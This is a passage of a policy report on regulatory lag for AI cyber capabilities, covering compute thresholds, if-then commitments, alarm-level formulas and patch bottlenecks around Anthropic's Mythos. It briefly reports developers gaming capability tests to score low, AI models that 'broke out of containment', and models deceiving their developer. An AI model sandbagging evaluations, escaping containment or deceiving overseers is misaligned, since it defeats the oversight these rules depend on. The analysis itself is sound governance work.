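
| Time to pass the law | Growth if d = 8 months | Growth if d = 4.7 months |
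|---|---|---|
| 8 months (Digital Omnibus) | 2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 17 months (average at first reading) | 4.4-fold | 12-fold |
| 39 months (AI Act) | 29-fold | 315-fold |

Faster procedure would help a great deal, but even an EU law passed at average speed would come into force in a noticeably different world from the one its drafters knew.

These factors compare speeds and do not measure harm. A model that goes from 1-minute to 29-minute tasks may still be of little use to an attacker, while one that only doubles from 10 hours to 20 might become able to take over a small company's network, like the one in AISI's 20-hour range. Harm also depends on who has the model, how well the targets have patched their systems, and whether defenders got the model first.

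The 4.7-month estimate covers progress since late 2024, after the Act entered into force, so cyber horizons did not necessarily grow 315-fold while the EU was drafting it. Growth also does not automatically make a law obsolete, since a definition like the Act's "systemic risk" changes as the most advanced models improve.

### Can anyone measure the lag?

According to *Regulatory lags for new technology*, most research models delays in heavily regulated industries, and little of it compiles data on how long new technologies usually go without rules.

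Failure First tried to measure this lag for AI. For each failure, it looks for four dates: when someone first documented the problem in public, when a non-binding framework acknowledged it, when a binding law covered it, and when an enforcement body could act. The lag runs from the first date to the last. The median is 2,032 days, or about five and a half years. The longest lag, for racial bias in an algorithm that US courts use to predict reoffending, was over eight years. The shortest was 65 days, after a self-driving Waymo car had a near miss with a school bus. That case had a visible incident, media attention and a regulator with power over the product.

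The median is based on only nine cases because the other 81 have not reached enforcement. A median for all 90 cannot be calculated yet, since more than half are still open. Failure First also compares its AI figure with 12 to 36 months for aviation. The aviation figure measures how long regulators take to approve a new type of aircraft, so the comparison does not show that aviation rules arrive sooner.

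Liu proposes a separate indicator for each part of the lag. Reporting latency is how long officials wait for data about what companies have deployed. Institutional response time is the time from a verified signal to a response that Liu counts as ending the lag. Liu would also record coverage, the share of deployments that officials can see, because a government may respond quickly to the few cases it knows about and miss the rest.

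The response to Mythos Preview shows why coverage matters. The United States took its first binding step, export controls, on June 12, 2026, 66 days after the announcement. That was about as quick as in the Waymo case, but the controls applied to two models from one company, and officials lifted them within three weeks.

The starting date matters even more. The same step took 401 days counted from the NCSC's assessment of May 2025, but more than eight years counted from the first public warning, as Failure First would count it. Brundage and colleagues described the danger in February 2018. All three figures are correct, so a fair comparison between governments would have to fix the starting rule in advance. Otherwise, each government could choose the rule that makes it look fastest.

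Other proposals try to measure regulators directly. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* suggests tracking how fast an agency investigates, how late its guidance is and whether it has enough staff. It follows the Basel accords, which turned the vague goal of safe banks into numbers that auditors can check. The speed of an investigation doesn't measure its quality, but staffing figures and guidance dates would be easy to publish and would reveal a problem before a crisis did.

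### When "lag" is another name for deliberation

Some scholars think the whole complaint is badly framed. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects that the image of a race treats law and technology as if each were at a measurable stage of progress. What people call lag is really several different legal problems, and Mythos raised them to very different degrees:

- **Uncertainty about what the law means.** There was little of this, because breaking into a computer is a crime whether or not an AI model helped.
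- **Rules that cover too much or too little.** California's SB 53 leaves out most AI-assisted attacks in which a person makes the important decisions.
- **Rules whose premise has gone.** The 90-day disclosure convention is a custom and not a law, but it has this problem, because another model may now find the same flaw during the wait.
- **A need for new law.** This is where people disagree most, for example about whether the state should require early access for defenders.

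Dickinson argues that new law is rarely needed. The law of fraud, negligence and trespass does not depend on the tool someone uses, and courts can apply it once the facts are known. A detailed rule takes a lot of work to write in advance and soon goes out of date, while a general standard such as reasonable care leaves the details to a judge who can see what happened. Dickinson and Frazier write that "time is not of the essence" and that lawmakers are far more likely to err by rushing than by waiting.

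There is decent evidence that old law already constrains AI. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 68 cases in which developers delayed or withheld a product in the EU or UK, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. The chief cause was data protection law, which the EU adopted in 2016, years before ChatGPT. But some of the specialists surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues criticised regulators for failing to enforce that law against ChatGPT.

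The 2026 case supports part of this argument, since both the June order's section on prosecutions and the export controls relied on existing law. But the government still had to improvise the export controls.

Leaving the problem to courts looks much less promising. A lawsuit or prosecution comes after the damage, and hackers working for a foreign state will seldom appear before a judge. Attackers may now need less than a day to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, while the Supreme Court took 35 years to rule on the main anti-hacking statute. Dickinson would answer that the statute was a hasty, technology-specific law, and treats it as a warning against writing more of them. That is a fair criticism of the statute's breadth, but it doesn't address how slowly courts act.

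Most of the American delay is also hard to describe as deliberation. Deliberation should involve weighing a particular measure, as Governor Newsom did when he vetoed SB 1047 and gave his reasons. The federal government dropped its light reporting requirement of 2023 along with the rest of Biden's order. The public argument over its replacement took only a few weeks in May 2026, after Mythos arrived.

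Much of what governments lacked that spring was testers and the people and money to repair software, rather than rules. The case against hasty statutes does not apply to paying for either, and Dickinson and Frazier themselves want lawmakers to develop real expertise before they add new duties. A larger budget for CAISI in 2025 would have been consistent with both sides of the argument.

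## Thresholds and triggers that tie rules to capability

An EU law takes 17 months on average to pass, and in that time the length of security task that AI models can handle may grow 4- to 12-fold. Legislators can reduce this problem by writing a rule before anyone knows which models it will cover. The rule's duties begin when a model or company meets an observable condition, called a trigger. The trigger can be a compute threshold, which is a legally specified amount of computation used to train a model, or a capability threshold, which is a specified level of ability shown in tests. If a trigger works, it removes most of the decision lag, because the debate about what to do has already taken place.

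| Line | What it measures | Who applies it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations (EU) | Training compute | The developer, with the European Commission able to disagree | Risk tests, safeguards and incident reports |
| 10^26 operations (California, New York) | Training compute | The developer | A short public report on each new model, and incident reports |
| $500 million a year (California, New York) | Revenue of developers already past 10^26 | The developer | A published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
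| Levels in company safety frameworks | Capability | The developer | Whatever safeguards the developer promised |
| Classified benchmark (Executive Order 14409) | Hacking ability | The director of the NSA | Voluntary early access for the government |

### Compute thresholds

Article 51 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. American thresholds are ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10^26 as a temporary threshold until the Commerce Department could define a better one. California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and New York's RAISE Act use the same figure.

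Training a standard language model takes roughly

C = 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. A model with 4 × 10^11 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens therefore needs

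6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

operations. That is well above the EU line and only about a third of the way to the American one. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is about this size, so it would count as a systemic risk in Brussels but would not be a frontier model in Sacramento.

The main advantage of this measure is that a developer can calculate it before training starts. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Act's recitals say that companies have to reserve computing power well ahead, so they should know in advance that they will cross the threshold. They then have two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office, and can argue that their model is an exception that poses no systemic risk.

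Both systems also try to stop developers from avoiding the thresholds by splitting up training. SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. In the EU, a business that modifies someone else's model takes on its own duties if the modification uses more than a third of the threshold compute, according to Pinsent Masons. It is harder to stop a developer from ending training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under SB 53's threshold. The developer would lose very little capability by doing so.

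Biden's order had two further thresholds that later laws dropped. One was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, presumably because a specialised model could be dangerous at a much smaller size. The other covered computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Real clusters never run at full capacity, so they would take longer, but a government that knew where they all were would have had a good idea of who could train a frontier model.

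### Why compute is a weakening guide to capability

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of language performance about every eight months. EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023. If that pace of improvement held, a model that needed 10^25 operations then would need about 4.4 × 10^23 in December 2026, less than a twentieth as much.

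Some designs also use far less compute than their size suggests. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU line. DeepSeek built its R1 model on top of V3, and the extra training probably did not triple the total. R1 was one of the models that recognised the FreeBSD flaw when Stanislav Fort showed it the right piece of code. Mythos Preview could do far more, but a model under both lines could already do part of the work.

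Training compute also leaves out how users run a model later. Xavier points to large recent gains from post-training and from letting models compute for longer on each task, and concludes that rules tied only to training scale are likely to be incomplete. SB 53 counts post-training, but no training threshold can count test-time compute, because users decide how much to buy after the model is released. AISI found that each tenfold increase in test-time compute brought a similar gain in its simulated attacks, so the same model may be of little use to an attacker with $10 to spend and considerable use to one with $10,000.

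A fixed compute threshold therefore becomes too strict relative to the best models, because mediocre models eventually exceed it too. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months. The threshold also becomes too lax relative to the danger, because developers need less and less compute to reach a given ability.

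France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise the threshold, which would ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025). Someone worried about software flaws could reasonably ask for a lower one. The Act tells the Commission to keep the thresholds in line with "the state of the art" but does not say whether to raise or lower them. It gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper hardware is mostly a reason to raise it.

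The practical case for raising the threshold is fairly strong. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If they have to supervise dozens of models far from the frontier, they will have less time for the few that matter. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is unusually capable. A higher threshold would therefore suit a small staff better, provided the Commission uses that power.

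Compute still works reasonably well as a first filter. Policymakers can use it to decide which developers have to run tests, then use the results to decide what else those developers must do.

### Revenue thresholds

New York originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on compute in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law instead uses California's test of more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies.

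A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small companies paperwork they may not be able to afford, but revenue is a very poor measure of danger. The threshold also lags, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A start-up whose sales pass $500 million in mid-2027 would not count as a large developer until January 2028, whatever its model could do in the meantime. Until then it would have to publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework.

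California's legislature acknowledged this gap in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Rules for those models would then face the decision lag again.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model can do some dangerous thing, its developer will have certain safeguards in place before going further. The research non-profit METR helped develop the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies told governments that they would set thresholds for severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

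Capability thresholds are appealing partly because people who disagree about how capable AI will become can make the same commitment. A developer who thinks AI will never be much good at hacking expects that a commitment triggered by hacking ability will never take effect.

The frameworks define dangerous cyber capability differently. OpenAI's, as revised in April 2025, has two levels. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by finding and exploiting useful flaws automatically. It is "Critical" if, with suitable tools, it can find and build working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one. Google DeepMind's framework is based on how much a model would help attackers cause serious harm, and adds an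 "alert threshold" somewhat below the level it treats as dangerous. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyber operations as a subject for further study, with no formal threshold.

At least two of these thresholds have had some effect. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the cyber alert threshold, though not the dangerous level itself, and said it would test more often and speed up work on safeguards. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyber. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model had reached that level, but it applied the safeguards anyway and set up a scheme to give vetted security professionals fuller access.

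These are companies' own accounts, but they are still decent evidence that a written threshold can prompt action before there is proof of harm. They do not show that such action requires a threshold. Anthropic made the strictest release decision of that spring when it restricted Mythos Preview, although it had no formal cyber threshold the year before. Under OpenAI's thresholds, Mythos Preview might well have come close to "Critical", since it found flaws in every major operating system and browser and wrote working exploits overnight.

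Laws have started to build on these documents. SB 53 requires a large developer to define its own capability thresholds, publish them in a framework and comply with it. The developer can later change the framework, and even weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's amended law is very similar, and a developer's first failure to follow its own framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. Because developers can be fined for breaking their commitments but not for setting weak ones, they have a clear incentive to commit to little.

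The EU has a similar problem. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office has to enforce definitions that developers partly wrote themselves. For example, developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose that these were choices. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would make companies much easier to compare, but it would not by itself raise a low standard.

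### How far below the danger the alarm should be

A threshold set exactly at the dangerous level will trigger a response too late. Tests are infrequent and responses take time, so more capable models will follow the first one to cross the threshold before anything changes. The threshold therefore needs to be set below the dangerous level, by a larger margin the faster capabilities double.

Suppose capability doubles every d months, tests take place every T months, and the response takes R months to have its full effect. Let A be the level that sets off the alarm and D the level that is dangerous. In the worst case, models reach A the day after a test. Nobody notices for T months, and the response takes another R. By then capability has grown to

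A × 2^((T + R)/d)

For this to be no higher than D, the alarm has to be at

A = D × 2^(−(T + R)/d)

If tests run every 3 months, a response takes 3 more, and the doubling time is 4.7 months, the alarm must be set at 2^(−6/4.7), or about 41 percent, of the dangerous level. If the danger began when AI could do security tasks that take an expert 40 hours, officials would have to act when it could do tasks that take about 16.5 hours.

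| Months between tests | Months to respond | Alarm level if d = 4.7 | Alarm level if d = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 55% | 71% |
| 3 | 3 | 41% | 59% |
| 6 | 3 | 27% | 46% |
| 3 | 12 | 11% | 27% |
| 3 | 39 | 0.2% | 2.6% |

Saving a month on testing helps as much as saving a month on responding. Xavier suggests that public bodies review their AI controls every quarter or every half-year. On the faster estimate, the alarm would be set at 41 percent with quarterly reviews and 27 percent with half-yearly ones.

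The bottom row uses the 39 months that the AI Act took from proposal to entry into force. With a 40-hour danger level and the faster doubling time, the trigger would have to be set at tasks of about five minutes. AISI put the models of early 2023 at under ten minutes, so this trigger might well have been reached within six months of ChatGPT's release. A trigger is therefore not much use if it only starts a legislative debate. The measure has to be drafted, authorised and funded beforehand, so that R covers only putting it into effect.

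The derivation optimistically assumes smooth growth. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Protecting against another jump of that size means adding 7 to T + R, which lowers the alarm from 41 percent to about 15 percent, or to six hours in the 40-hour example. Poor measurement also requires a lower alarm. If tests reveal only half of what a well-funded attacker could get out of a model, every figure in the table has to be halved.

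On the other hand, a 15 percent threshold would normally be crossed more than a year before the danger arrived, and some crossings would be false alarms. It seems sensible to keep the early response light, for instance more frequent tests and a warning to software makers, and to save restrictions on release for a higher threshold. SB 53 expressly allows developers to set tiered thresholds.

### Gaming the tests, and keeping them secret

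When a high test score has expensive consequences, the people running the test have less reason to push for one. Without cheating, a developer can get a lower score by giving the model a mediocre scaffold, stopping after a few attempts, or testing an early version and releasing a later one. AISI's results, including a large gain from a better scaffold, suggest that these choices affect the score a lot. A developer may err on the side of caution, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, but a rule should not depend on that.

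Government testing avoids this conflict of interest but creates others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for the classified American benchmark and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

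The proposal acknowledges that another step takes time. If it added a month to a three-month response, the alarm in the example above would have to be set at about 36 percent instead of 41. That seems a reasonable trade for a second opinion on a decision that companies cannot see and will find hard to contest.

### Have officials used their powers to update the rules?

Legislators know that technical thresholds become outdated, so they often give someone the power to change them. The European Commission has the strongest power of this kind. It can change the 10^25 threshold with a delegated act, a measure it adopts by itself under authority granted in a law. Parliament and the member states can object, but the Commission does not need them to vote in favour. Article 51 is also worded as a duty, since the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary.

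In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would brief member states that September on plans to update the threshold, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to one, and the threshold remained at 10^25 in the text of July 27, 2026. Procedure was not the obstacle, since the EU had meanwhile passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, in about eight months. Bertuzzi describes a conflict between adaptability and legal predictability. Any change would also have disappointed either newly covered companies or people who wanted the newly exempt ones covered.

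The EU's other trigger is the "qualified alert". *Article 90* (AI Act Service Desk) lets a panel of independent scientists warn the AI Office if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel's rules on EUR-Lex require at least a simple majority for an alert. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year before its full powers began in August 2026. But it didn't appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for about ten of those twelve months, including when Mythos was announced.

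Members of the panel have since contributed to the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken out of containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The account mentions the AI Office's first enforcement actions, but no qualified alert.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California Assembly analysis, but amendments removed that power. Under the final law, the Department of Technology only recommends each year whether to update the definitions, and the legislature must pass another bill to change them. The department's first report is due by January 1, 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, in the state's register of reports,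 shows none filed so far.

The law also requires the department to consider whether developers can work out early if a definition covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria are sensible, but they all favour counting operations and dollars over testing what a model can do.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value will depend partly on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. New York has copied the definition, so if California fails to update it, it could become outdated elsewhere too.

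| Power | Available from | Used by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department replaces the stopgap 10^26 line | October 2023 to January 2025 | Proposed a rule, never finished it |
| European Commission moves the 10^25 line | August 2024 | No change in the July 2026 text |
| EU scientific panel sends a qualified alert | June 2026 | None publicly reported in November |
| California recommends new definitions | First report due January 2027 | Not yet |
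| New York's new AI office writes further rules | January 2027 | Not yet |

The record is short, and two of the powers have barely taken effect. But regulators did not use the two oldest to change a single threshold while AI went from being bad at finding flaws to finding thousands. This gives some support to the worry that they will never use such powers.

A law could raise or lower a threshold every year on a published schedule unless the regulator gave reasons to stop it, so the threshold would still change if the regulator did nothing. Xavier goes further and proposes that some controls take effect automatically when certain capabilities or patterns of misuse appear. Nobody has tested this framework, and automatic rules would need better measurements than AISI or METR can currently provide for the strongest models.

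Others object that regulators already have too much discretion. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that "systemic risk" in the AI Act works less as a concrete threshold than as a stand-in for everything people do not know about these models. Companies cannot easily predict how officials will apply such a vague category, but the vagueness also let the Act cover automated hacking without a new vote. A legislature could limit this trade-off by fixing what the regulator measures and how far the threshold may move in a year, and letting the regulator choose only the number.

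On December 7, 2026, a California state senator introduced SB 27, which would limit how much computing power developers can devote to AI research and might cap the growth of capability. The government would decide how the limits change over time. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the bill because of the urgency, but would not have endorsed something similar a year earlier for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively.

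### Expiry dates, reviews and other triggers

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This suits emergency powers. The Atlantic Council, for example, has proposed letting emergency restrictions on a model lapse after 30 days. Sunset clauses are riskier for duties meant to be permanent, because a divided legislature may let a useful rule expire without deciding to.

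The most important time limit under discussion in the United States is on a proposed ban on state and local AI rules. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced it. Three years is short for a statute, but cyber time horizons would grow about 23-fold over that period at the slower of AISI's two doubling times and about 200-fold at the faster one. It would therefore matter a great deal whether the draft's federal framework could adapt during those years.

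Review clauses are milder because they only require someone to look at the law again. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a yearly check of its lists of banned and high-risk uses, and a full evaluation by August 2029 and every four years after that. Four years is long enough for six doublings, even at the slower rate. The yearly check suits the pace of the technology much better, but it covers the lists of uses, which matter least for a general-purpose model that can hack.

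A start date can also depend on an event. The Commission originally planned to start the AI Act's high-risk duties once technical standards were ready, with backstop dates after which the duties would apply regardless. Legislators kept only the backstop dates, and they were probably right. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards by the time of the update. Industry experts help write these standards, and without a backstop they would have had little reason to hurry.

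Some people would link duties to the number of incidents. California will begin publishing anonymised information about critical safety incidents in 2027, which could supply the data, although SB 53 attaches no consequences to the total. The law's definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage, or else a model that deceives its own developer, so a thousand AI-assisted break-ins to small companies' networks might add nothing to the count. A broader definition would include them, but the count would then rise whenever reporting improved, even if attacks did not increase. Any trigger based on incidents would also take effect only after people had been harmed.

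Forecasts can trigger action before a capability arrives. The EU's Code of Practice already makes developers estimate when they will reach the next level of risk, and a government could agree in advance to release money for defence once its own forecasters gave a capability, say, a one-in-five chance of arriving within the lead time. None of the laws and orders discussed here ties spending to a forecast in this way. The forecasters would come under pressure from those who stood to gain or lose from the forecast, so they would need some independence from the ministry that pays for the response. Spending on software repairs would probably be the safest to tie to a forecast, because patched software is useful even if the forecast is wrong.

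## Preparing software defences before a capability spreads

Money for software repairs helps only if it reaches the stage that is delaying them. By mid-2026, that stage was the slow human work that comes after a flaw is found. A government that expected AI to find flaws in bulk could have strengthened that work beforehand.

### Where repairs get stuck

Anthropic has been scanning open-source software with its Claude models and publishes how many flaws get through each stage. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for November 2, 2026:

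| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed it was real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

The first bottleneck is checking candidate vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a candidate is only a crash or a hypothesis, so staff at six outside firms try to reproduce it and judge its severity. By November they had checked about a sixth of the candidates. Anthropic sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

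Maintainers are the next bottleneck. On May 22, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches. Over the next 164 days, maintainers received 3,491 more reports and released 532 patches. The number of reported but unpatched flaws roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear them, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some unchecked reports are wrong, maintainers decide not to fix some real flaws, and Anthropic may miss patches that come without a public notice.

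Writing a patch is often quick. In May, Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, presumably counting only flaws that already had a patch. Companies using its Claude Security tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A company can approve changes to its own code, but an open-source project has to wait for one of the few people who know the code well enough to judge whether a patch is right.

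*The next circle of security hell* (Górny, 2026) describes this from the perspective of the volunteers who package software for Linux. They also have to decide whether a reported flaw matters, often after someone has published it with an alarming severity score. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, thinks Anthropic's Glasswing project has produced little for the work it creates for maintainers. Its report, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), traces 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, and says attackers had used two of them. The curl project had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newest scanning service and confirmed six, all minor. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity,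 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of the checked findings are real, because Anthropic has marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates. But Anthropic counts duplicates as real, along with flaws that maintainers choose not to fix, so the rate can be accurate even if many findings are of no use to a maintainer.

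Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, makes a stronger reply to VulnCheck, which is that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without listing them in Anthropic's public record, so outsiders can measure only the repairs to open-source software. The critics have a good case on open-source software, because the evidence so far shows hundreds of repairs from nearly 38,000 findings.

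Published software flaws usually get a CVE record, a numbered entry in a shared public list that security teams use to decide what to patch. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 5,649 new records in April 2026, 12,252 in August and 17,223 in November, compared with about 4,000 a month in 2025. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reported a full-year forecast, and the actual count passed it in September.

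AI is probably the main cause of the increase, though APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also points to organisations clearing old backlogs and to the growing amount of software. The increase began before the Mythos announcement. Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026) reports that vulnerability reports on the code-hosting site GitHub quadrupled between January and March compared with the previous 90 days, with no single reporter accounting for more than about 3 percent of them.

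NIST's US National Vulnerability Database adds details to records of software flaws, such as which products a flaw affects. It fell behind in early 2024 and never caught up. On April 15, eight days after the Mythos announcement, NIST (2026) stopped trying to analyse every record and set the old backlog aside. In 2025, its best year, it had analysed nearly 42,000 records, or about 3,500 a month. Almost five times that monthly number arrived in November 2026. When NIST skips a record, a hospital's security team may have to work out for itself whether the flaw affects its equipment.

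The last delay is in installing patches. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026) and Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* report, from Verizon's annual study of data breaches, that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as known to be under attack, down from 38 percent a year earlier.

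### The 20-hour claim

IAPS took its estimate of 20 hours between a flaw's disclosure and a working exploit from a tracker called the Zero Day Clock. For every flaw with a known exploit, the tracker measures the time from the flaw's publication in the National Vulnerability Database to the earliest exploit any of its sources recorded. The median fell from 771 days in 2018 to 84 days in 2021 and 4 hours in 2024, according to Resilient Cyber (2026).

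In *Zero Day Clock*, Jericho (2026) objects that the tracker does not define its terms clearly. A "working exploit" might be a fragile demonstration, a reliable tool or a real attack. Jericho also points out that almost nobody kept lists of exploited flaws in 2018. If attackers used a flaw in 2018 but nobody recorded it until 2021, the tracker may show a three-year gap that never existed.

Averages for recent flaws have the opposite bias, because the slow attacks on those flaws have not happened yet. Suppose attackers first exploit three flaws 5, 50 and 500 days after publication. Someone who checks after 100 days sees only the first two and calculates an average of about 28 days, when the true average is 185. StackHawk (2026), a security company that finds the overall trend convincing, also cautions that 2026 is a partial year.

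The starting times can be wrong too. MITRE, which runs the CVE list, has acknowledged inaccurate publication times in 87 percent of its own recent records (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). A one-day error hardly affects a two-year gap, but it is longer than a 20-hour gap.

Other companies measure the speed of attacks differently. Carrier Management (2026) quotes an average from the security firm Recorded Future. Rapid7 (2026) measures how soon a flaw joins CISA's list, and VulnCheck (2026) looks for the earliest evidence of an attack.

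| Source | What it measures | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Clock, as IAPS reports it | Average time from disclosure to working exploit | 23 days | 20 hours |
| Recorded Future, in Carrier Management | Average time attackers take to exploit a flaw | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Rapid7 | Median time from publication to CISA's list | 8.5 days | 5 days |
| VulnCheck | Median time from publication to evidence of an attack | 120 days | 80 days |

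All four measures fell, so attackers seem to be getting faster. But the measures cover only the minority of flaws that somebody exploited or wrote an exploit for. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 percent of those published. About 200 were attacked within 31 days of publication, almost the same as the 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024, according to The Next Web (2026).

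Attacks usually follow quickly once someone has published a working demonstration. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that 88 percent of attacks with a public demonstration began within 48 hours of its release. It makes sense to plan to patch within hours when a demonstration is public and the system is reachable from the internet, and to give most other flaws lower priority. Even instant patching would not prevent every attack, because attackers were already using almost a quarter of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data by the day those flaws were published.

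### Early access through Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview before anyone else could use it. The project began on April 7 with a group of launch partners, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. By May 22, these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. OpenAI started a similar programme on May 7.

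A software maker with its own security staff can use early access almost immediately. But the first group included few organisations from some important industries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries on June 2, partly to add power, water and healthcare, which had by then lost eight weeks. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the best tools.

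In August, Anthropic began letting business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product that lists flaws and suggests patches (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers can't give the model their own instructions, so a criminal who gets into the product can't simply ask it for an exploit. This is a sensible compromise between restricting a model to a few hundred organisations and releasing it to everyone, and with enough preparation a developer could offer such a product from the start.

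In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models and criticises Anthropic for asking people to trust data it will not release. Even if he is right, early access could still be useful, because many organisations started searching their code only after the announcement. But their head start over attackers would have been shorter than it seemed.

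### Paying for repairs and changing disclosure

Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups and in August announced another $35 million in credits for using its models. Credits pay for computing, but the main shortage is of people. A rough estimate suggests that governments could afford to hire them. If each of the 4,458 unpatched reports took a skilled engineer two days to resolve, the backlog would take about 40 person-years. At $250,000 per person-year, that would cost about $10 million, as much as the annual budget of CAISI, the US testing centre.

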